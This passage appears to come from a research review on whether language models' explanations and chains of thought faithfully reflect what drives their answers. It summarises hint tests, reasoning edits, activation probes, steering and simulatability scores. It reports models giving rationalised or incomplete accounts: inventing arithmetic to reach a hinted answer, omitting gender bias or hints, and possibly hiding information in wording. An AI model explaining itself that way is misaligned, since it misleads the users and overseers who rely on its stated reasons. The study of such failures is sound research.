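Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted ordinary words until a model's prediction changed. Let f(x) be the prediction for the original input, x′ the input with inserted words W, and e′ the explanation of the new prediction. Their rule is:

if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and W ∩ e′ = ∅, then e′ is unfaithful

The second condition is that the explanation neither contains nor paraphrases the inserted words. A program checked only for the words themselves, but a manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases.

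In one example from e-SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit." The model's answer was that the second might or might not be true, and its explanation was that not all men are tall. After the experimenters inserted "blue" before "suit", the model correctly classified the sentences as contradictory, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the suit's color.

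Atanasova and colleagues trained small T5 models to explain their answers in four setups, including answering first and reasoning first. In the worst setup for each dataset, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37% of inputs from e-SNLI, 52% from ComVE (which asks which of two sentences violates common sense) and 59% from CoS-E (common-sense questions). No setup was consistently more faithful than the others, including those where the model reasoned first.

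These percentages count the inputs for which a search found an insertion that changed the prediction but was not mentioned in the explanation, so they don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. For the model with the 59% rate, the search found an insertion that changed the prediction for 67% of inputs, and for 88% of those it found one that the explanation did not mention. A longer search could find more. An inserted word might also change a prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is rare but did not test it.

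Another test builds a new input from the reasons in an explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original prediction, the model should make the same prediction again. On ComVE, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test.

### Measuring the size of the effect

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in the inserted-word test. A model can pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so it counts a rise from 49% to 51% in an answer's probability but ignores a rise from 1% to 49%.

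They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after it, P and Q:

TVD = ½ Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

With two possible answers, the rise from 49% to 51% gives a distance of 0.02, and the rise from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. Siegel and colleagues then calculate the correlation between the effect of each insertion, Iᵢ, and whether the explanation mentions it, Mᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

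r = Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − M̄)²]

Here Ī and M̄ are averages. Suppose that four inserted words have effects of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that mentions only the first two scores 0.96. A model that mentions only the first and third scores 0.19, although it also mentions two words, because it omits a word with a large effect and includes one with a small effect. Copying the whole input no longer helps, because mentioning every word doesn't show which ones mattered.

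The two tests disagree about Meta's Llama 2 70B when it answers first and then explains:

| Dataset | Omitted words that changed the answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 70% | 0.17 |

The explanations for ECQA score best on the older measure but worst on the new one, because they tend to repeat much of the question and so mention most inserted words whether or not those words affect the answer. On e-SNLI, the correlation rose from 0.25 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for the largest. This is some evidence that the explanations are faithful, but they are still far from a reliable guide to what drove an answer.

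Calculating these distances requires the model's answer probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler score that requires only the answers themselves. It correlates mentions with whether the answer changed, and it predicts most of the variation in the original score.

### Comparing concepts with what explanations cite

Changing single words is a poor way to test explanations that refer to concepts such as age or experience. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes whole concepts instead. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited age, traits and skills. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials, and none of the explanations in either set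 of trials mentioned gender.

To test a concept systematically, GPT-4o rewrites the question with other values of that concept or removes it, leaving the rest unchanged. Let x be the original question, x_c the version with value c, and n the number of alternative values. The causal effect (CE) of the concept is the average change in the model's answer probabilities:

CE = (1/n) Σ D(P(y | x_c) ‖ P(y | x)), summed over the n alternative values

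D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵧ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often explanations cite the concept as an influence:

EE = (1/(n + 1)) Σ P(explanation cites the concept | x_c), summed over all n + 1 values, including the original

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. A high score means that explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with small effects.

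One question, from a test of social bias, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Concept | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
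| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited the least important kind of evidence and never the most important. A direct calculation gives a correlation of about −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model combines information from all the questions, which makes estimates from a few concepts less erratic.

GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell who was incompetent, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the experimenters removed the information about the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no clearer. Matton and colleagues think that mentioning wealth triggers safety training against stereotypes, which the explanation leaves out. The undisclosed influence made GPT-4o's answer more cautious, whereas GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias.

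Across 30 such questions, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the scores are weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. On medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. The method also works less well for concepts that depend on each other, because it may be impossible to change one without changing the other.

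### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models to support their objection that such tests mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. The test flagged at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then applied two other tests to the flagged texts: one replaces the chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changes, and the other makes the model unlearn a reasoning step. For Llama 3.2 3B, the unlearning test counted at least half of the flagged texts it could assess as faithful, for every dataset and hint. The test with dots counted up to 60% as faithful for the same model. These results show that many of the flagged texts were connected to the answers, though a text can influence an answer without giving the right reasons for it.

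They also generated 128 responses to each question. If n of them switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention in k random draws is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the models use the hint every time but have room to mention it only sometimes.

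A score of 0.9 is possible even when most responses omit the hint. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user normally sees only one response, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Extra responses barely raised the small models' scores for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this rules out occasional, random faithfulness, because that should raise scores similarly for every hint. But if each response has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is still only about 1.6%, which would also look flat. The flat curves could therefore occur with or without random faithfulness.

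Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and chain-of-thought c. Adding a hint changes the question to x_h, and the model then writes a different chain-of-thought, c_h. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

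The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model receives the reasoning written under the hint but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. On some datasets it was larger than the direct effect. So these chains of thought influenced the models' answers.

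But this doesn't make them faithful. If a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for Hohokam, that argument will make the model more likely to choose Hohokam even after the hint is removed. The reader still doesn't learn why the model argued for Hohokam.

Zaman and Srivastava's own judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the two alternative tests on texts that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

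Barez and colleagues briefly reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount is still dangerous. This is reasonable advice for someone deploying a model, but it doesn't answer the objection that the tests measure the wrong thing. Their completeness requirement is a better answer, because a hint that flips the decision is clearly a critical cause.

Some flagged rationales also give false reasons. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended at 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint. In Chua and Evans's example, the model linked mound building to the Mississippian culture without the hint, but to the Hohokam with it. The rationale was not just incomplete, because a stated fact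 changed to fit the hinted answer.

Every hint test already includes a run without the hint, so researchers could compare the rationales from the runs with and without it. They could then report separately how often the rationale only leaves out the hint and how often the stated facts also change.

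## Testing explanations by editing the reasoning and looking inside the model

Hint tests check whether a rationale mentions one known influence, but they reveal less about the steps the rationale contains. To test those steps, researchers edit the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes, or they examine the network's internal activity.

### Four edits to a chain-of-thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits, and other researchers have since made similar ones to driving rationales and medical reasoning. An experimenter can

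- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once,
- insert a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there,
- paraphrase the reasoning, or
- replace it with filler, such as rows of dots.

The opening figure of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* illustrates tests that edit the reasoning, using the example of 5!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 5. In the unedited reasoning, the model writes out the multiplication, gets 120 and gives that as its answer.

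| Edit | Text the model receives | Answer in the illustration | Result that shows dependence on what the text says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | 50 | The answer changes |
| Mistake | The same line, then a product of 100 | 100 | The answer follows the mistake |
| Paraphrase | "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5 = 120" | 120 | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Rows of dots | 100 | The answer gets worse |

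A model would give these answers if it needed its written steps. If it had memorized that 5! is 120, it would answer 120 after every edit, which would show that it didn't need them.

Paraphrasing is the only edit where an unchanged answer is reassuring. A model could store information that people can't read in its punctuation or word choice, and rewording would destroy that information. Filler text tests whether the model benefits only from extra computation, because the network does some computation for every word it processes, even meaningless ones.

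Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. After they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the assistant calculated 6%. This wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

Here are the results for five of the tasks. The shares of changed answers are averages over the different places where the cut or mistake could fall:

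| Task | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Reasoning can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers.

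Filler never improved accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So extra computation and codes hidden in the wording don't seem to explain why reasoning helped this model. But Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which filler dots let other models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after training with detailed supervision.

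Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. But they scored reasoning as less faithful when the model's answer stayed the same after they edited the reasoning, and a more capable model can answer more questions without written steps. The trend may therefore reflect greater ability more than a growing tendency to give false reasons.

### Harder tasks make the text matter more

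Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this link with difficulty on three small models. They took correct solutions with at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the shares of cases where it followed the error:

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
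|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate. Llama showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek model, which specialises in reasoning, followed errors much less often, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty.

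The comparison between sets is flawed because the experimenters changed numbers or operations in the maths problems but inserted false claims in the other two sets. Jia and Mu therefore ran further tests on Gemma. False claims misled it in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

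The type of edit matters more than this suggests. On the harder arithmetic problems, false claims misled Gemma in only 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points below the rate for wrong numbers. It seems that an edit must affect the calculation to show whether the model depends on its written steps.

Better evidence comes from comparing 29 subjects within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same. Gemma's answers followed the errors in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. But this difference could also arise because some edits confidently state a wrong answer, and a model that hasn't learned the fact may simply copy it. That would show that the text can change the model's answer, without showing that the model needs to reason in writing.

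The exact rates are also uncertain. Two people checked a sample of the automatic labels. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same but the differences between them shrank.

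A model that ignores an error inserted into its written reasoning may still have given a faithful account before the edit. It could have carried out the same steps internally and written them down correctly, without using the text to reach its answer. Jia and Mu therefore claim only to measure how the text affects the answer, not whether the text matches the model's computation.

### Editing a checklist

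Some systems have a model fill in a checklist or other structure before it decides, so that an expert can correct the decision by correcting an item. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether such corrections work. They used 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into a decision. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight weighted statements true or false, so changing a mark should change the grade by a known amount.

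Let m be the model's structure, C(m) the decision it implies, and y the model's actual decision. An asterisk marks the values after an edit. The two checks are

y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that passed both checks was on average about 18 to 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the check made before the edit. On the fourth task, checking statements against tables, it was 7 points lower.

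Random errors could explain part of this gap. A model that applies the rule correctly 85% of the time, regardless of edits, passes the check before the edit in 85% of cases but passes both checks in only about 72% (0.85²). This 13-point gap would appear even if the model had no tendency to ignore edits.

When the models had to pass the structure to a program that applied the rule, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The program prevents mistakes in applying the rule, but it also stops the model from deciding directly from the original input, so this result can't show which problem caused the gap.

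The code task shows that slips are only part of the explanation. The model traced a short program's variables step by step and then predicted its output. Qwen3-235B's prediction matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but the edited trace in only 17%. The model still had the program and its input, so it could work out the output without the trace.

Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. If a doctor corrects an error in a checklist, the diagnosis may therefore not change as expected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases may be harder.

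Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised the share passing both checks from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. If a hospital wants a checklist to determine a decision, an ordinary program should calculate that decision from the checklist.

### Whether edited reasoning is a fair test

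Edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues warn that the model's answer may then change because the text is strange, not because the edited step mattered. Lanham and colleagues saw a possible example when replacing the reasoning with long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks. Zaman and Srivastava use a single set of three dots instead, citing evidence that it gives more reliable measurements.

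An unchanged answer can also be misleading. A model that corrects an inserted error may have used its reasoning carefully, but anyone who checks only the final answer would conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish correcting an error from ignoring it, but their results depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that labeled the cases. Among the cases where Gemma did not follow the error, the share labeled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%.

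Jia and Mu agree that their edits are artificial, but they argue that how models react to a false step matters in practice because models increasingly receive text they did not write in the middle of a task, such as search results or another model's notes. They also found that when the models continued wrongly, they reused words from the inserted errors more often than when they ignored the errors. This suggests that the models were responding to the content of the errors and not just to their oddness.

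Comparing the same edit across tasks also helps, because the edited text should be about equally unusual in each. Another approach, which Levy and colleagues used with arithmetic problems, is to delete a sentence and let the model write what follows, so that the new text is the model's own.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations, which change from one layer of the network to the next. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will answer yes or no. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations while the model runs and check whether its answer changes.

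Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both methods on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activations x at the last point before the reasoning began, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

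w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result w is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely a new question's activations point along it, the more likely the probe considers a yes. To steer the model toward yes, the researchers added a multiple of this direction at each word the model wrote:

x′ = x + α · w

A negative α steers toward no.

They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen yes case a higher score than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. In a separate test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots or with a version edited to support the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models:

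| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This fits the idea that the models worked out those answers while writing. But replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the logic answers, far fewer than if the models had been guessing. The models may have computed some answers from the question only when they had to answer, which a probe at an earlier point could miss.

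Steering often reversed answers, more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. On a question about Lionel Messi, it made the model write that he is a basketball player, a false claim that supported the new answer. In other cases, the model stated correct facts and drew the opposite conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

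These examples are not typical of the steered texts. In a random sample of 200, a language model judged that 108 contained both false facts and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Strong steering can make a model incoherent. The researchers also applied the steering while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly toward one answer without changing an earlier decision.

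The results also don't carry over well to models trained to reason at length. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of their answers in the written reasoning.

Jia and Mu also found it harder to control the model's behavior than to predict it. Their probes could partly predict whether Gemma would follow an inserted error, but steering along a single direction never changed this reliably. Combining eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The probes' measured accuracy also depended on how the cases were labeled. One probe reached 99.9% accuracy with keyword-based labels, but only 75% after a language model relabeled the cases, because the original labels partly reflected the type of edit.

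### Detecting motivated reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They call this motivated reasoning, as distinct from cases where the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. They gave Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B questions from four multiple-choice sets, each with a hint. The hint came from an expert, a tag or an earlier answer by the model. For the expert and tag hints, they removed responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

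Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted whether the hint would change its answer, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. This is well above guessing but would produce many errors in practice. On the narrower task of separating motivated cases from those where the hint matched the model's own answer, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

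The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from many labeled examples of the same kind of hint and question, while GPT-5-nano received only a description of the task. A stronger or specially trained monitor might do better. Mirtaheri and Belkin also have not shown that what their probes detect causes the model to follow the hint, or that the method works outside multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

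Another of their probes predicted the hinted option from Qwen's activations as the model reasoned about MMLU questions with an expert hint. In one layer, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. The hint seems to become relevant again as the model prepares to answer. But across the experiments, probes could recover the hint even when the model did not follow it, so finding it in the activations does not prove that it influenced the answer.

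### Two cases inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes test for one chosen piece of information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to trace the steps between a prompt and Claude 3.5 Haiku's output. They built a more readable copy of part of the network from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then mapped how active features affected one another and tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

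For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the word.

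The same method produced the addition example described earlier, in which the model computed 36 + 59. One route estimated the size of the sum while another computed its exact last digit, and together they gave 95. The model's explanation, adding the digits and carrying the one, describes neither route. The model wrote it only when asked afterward, so the example is evidence about explanations written after an answer, not about reasoning written before one.

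Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give independent evidence that models add in unfamiliar ways. They found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by rotating these points. Schools teach a different method, so a model that describes the school method is probably repeating how people explain addition.

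In the trigonometry problem described earlier, the model worked backward from a hinted answer of 4. This is a worse failure because the model wrote the reasoning before its answer. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Someone checking the multiplication would find it correct, and only an independent calculation of the cosine would expose the failure.

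A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, compares this to how the model writes rhymes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, the model often activated features for the word that would end it, such as "rabbit", and then wrote toward that word. Planning toward a known ending is useful in a poem, but in a calculation it produces a rationalisation.

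These cases prove that such mechanisms exist but don't show that they are common. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their maps captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose which successes to present.

### Why the explanation and the computation differ

Barez and colleagues propose two causes based on how these networks work. One is that a network computes many things in parallel, while text describes them one at a time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise part of the eight times table and carry out a division all at once, but a sequence of steps can describe only one of these routes.

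The other cause is redundancy. A model might retrieve the square root of 144 from memory, calculate it, and match the problem to similar ones in its training data, all at the same time. If an experimenter blocks one route, another can produce the same answer. Barez and colleagues cite research that calls this the Hydra effect.

Redundancy is also a problem for the tests. If either the written steps or the model's memory would be enough to give the right answer, deleting the steps changes nothing, even if the model had been using them. An ablation test can therefore show that a step was unnecessary on that occasion, but not that it played no part.

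Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. Both also explain omissions better than falsehoods. Parallel computation could explain why a model mentions only one of the two ways it computed 95, but not why it falsely describes carrying the one. Training is a more likely cause of the false description, because models learn to explain arithmetic from texts in which people describe their own methods.

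The limits may matter less for long problems. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word, so for a problem with many dependent steps it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this argument and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite work by Kudo and colleagues in which some models seem to form their answers gradually as they write out multi-step arithmetic.

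### When an early guess is not a rationalisation

A probe that predicts the answer before the reasoning begins does not prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation. A doctor's first impression may predict her diagnosis in most cases, but she can still suspect heart disease on seeing a patient and change her mind after reading the test results.

The section on written explanations introduced two hypothetical models, A and B, whose answers an observer could predict equally well before they wrote anything. Switching the rationale hardly affects model A's answer but usually reverses model B's, so only model A's answer is effectively fixed in advance.

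Cox and colleagues found a similar contrast. On anachronisms, their probes predicted answers almost perfectly, yet opposite reasoning changed more than half of those answers in every model. They describe these answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them. On social behavior, the probes did just as well, but opposite reasoning changed at most 38% of answers and usually under 20%, so those early answers look much more like settled decisions.

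Reasoning that a model writes after reaching a conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. One of the anachronism questions describes a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model may recognise at once that the phone is out of place, and then write that iPhones did not exist during the Second World War. That explanation could accurately report what the model recognised, even though it was written afterwards.

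A model that changes its answer after reading opposite reasoning may be deferring to whatever text it is given, so the change doesn't prove that it checked the reasoning carefully. A better test would collect many chains of thought from the model itself, find the ones that favor the opposite answer, and check whether the model's answer changes with them.

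## Testing explanations by prediction, and training models to pass

If an explanation correctly reports what drove a decision, a reader should become better at predicting the model's decisions on similar cases. A doctor who learns that a model flagged a patient because of his age should expect it to clear a younger man with the same results. Researchers call this property simulatability. They can measure it without knowing what happened inside the model, by running the model on the similar cases and counting how many decisions the reader predicted correctly.

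*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models such as GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation was imprecise. The models' explanations often failed this test, and the ones people found more plausible were no more precise. Training a model to please human raters may therefore do little to make its explanations accurate.

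### Measuring what an explanation adds

A reader may predict correctly without any explanation, so accuracy alone proves little. Hase and colleagues had already dealt with this in 2020 by subtracting the accuracy that an observer reaches without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues, whose *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplied the heart disease example, also adjust for how much room there was to improve. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

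NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the NSG is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A six-point gain from a starting accuracy of 50% would score only 0.12. A score of 1 means no errors remain, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

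To calculate it, Mayne and colleagues had a model decide on a case and explain its decision. They then picked a second case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Another language model, the predictor, guessed the first model's decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Using real records avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions produce, and it lets two features change together.

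They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about car crashes. Explanations from every model helped, with NSG between 11% and 37%. These are some of the results, averaged over five predictors:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
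|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but a model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. Subject matter made a larger difference than size. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 43% on diabetes and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%).

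Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the most likely answer would give an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the raw chain-of-thought did, although they were about a fifth as long (135 words against 722). This may be because the models were asked to name the important features only in the explanation.

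### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the smallest Qwen model, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may be hard to predict either way.

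One GPT-5.2 case does deserve the label. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader would expect it to continue straight whoever was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle could not have produced both choices, but a preference for saving women would explain both.

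Such concealment of social bias was not the main pattern in the results. In the income data, explanations were 1.6 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, the highest ratio was 1.8, for patients who differed in radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features. However, their income task gave models little reason to hide anything, and Matton and colleagues found explanations that left out the influence of social bias.

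### Whether older tests are losing their signal

Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests and searches for contradictions will stop working as models improve. A hint test can't measure faithfulness if the model ignores the hint. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Simulatability avoids the problem because even a perfect model must change its answer when relevant facts change.

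The trend holds for contradictions, which Arcuschin and colleagues rarely found in the best models. The effect of hints has been more persistent. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), one set of hints still changed 35% of the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave to exam questions.

NSG could have a similar problem as predictors improve. Once a predictor is right 98% of the time without explanations, a one-point change in accuracy moves the score by 50 percentage points, so the score would mostly reflect random errors. The score already depends on the predictor. Calculated from the published accuracies, NSG is 33 to 36% for the three weaker predictors and about 24% for the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

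### People gain more confidence than accuracy

All the predictors in these experiments were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants read GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted its answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

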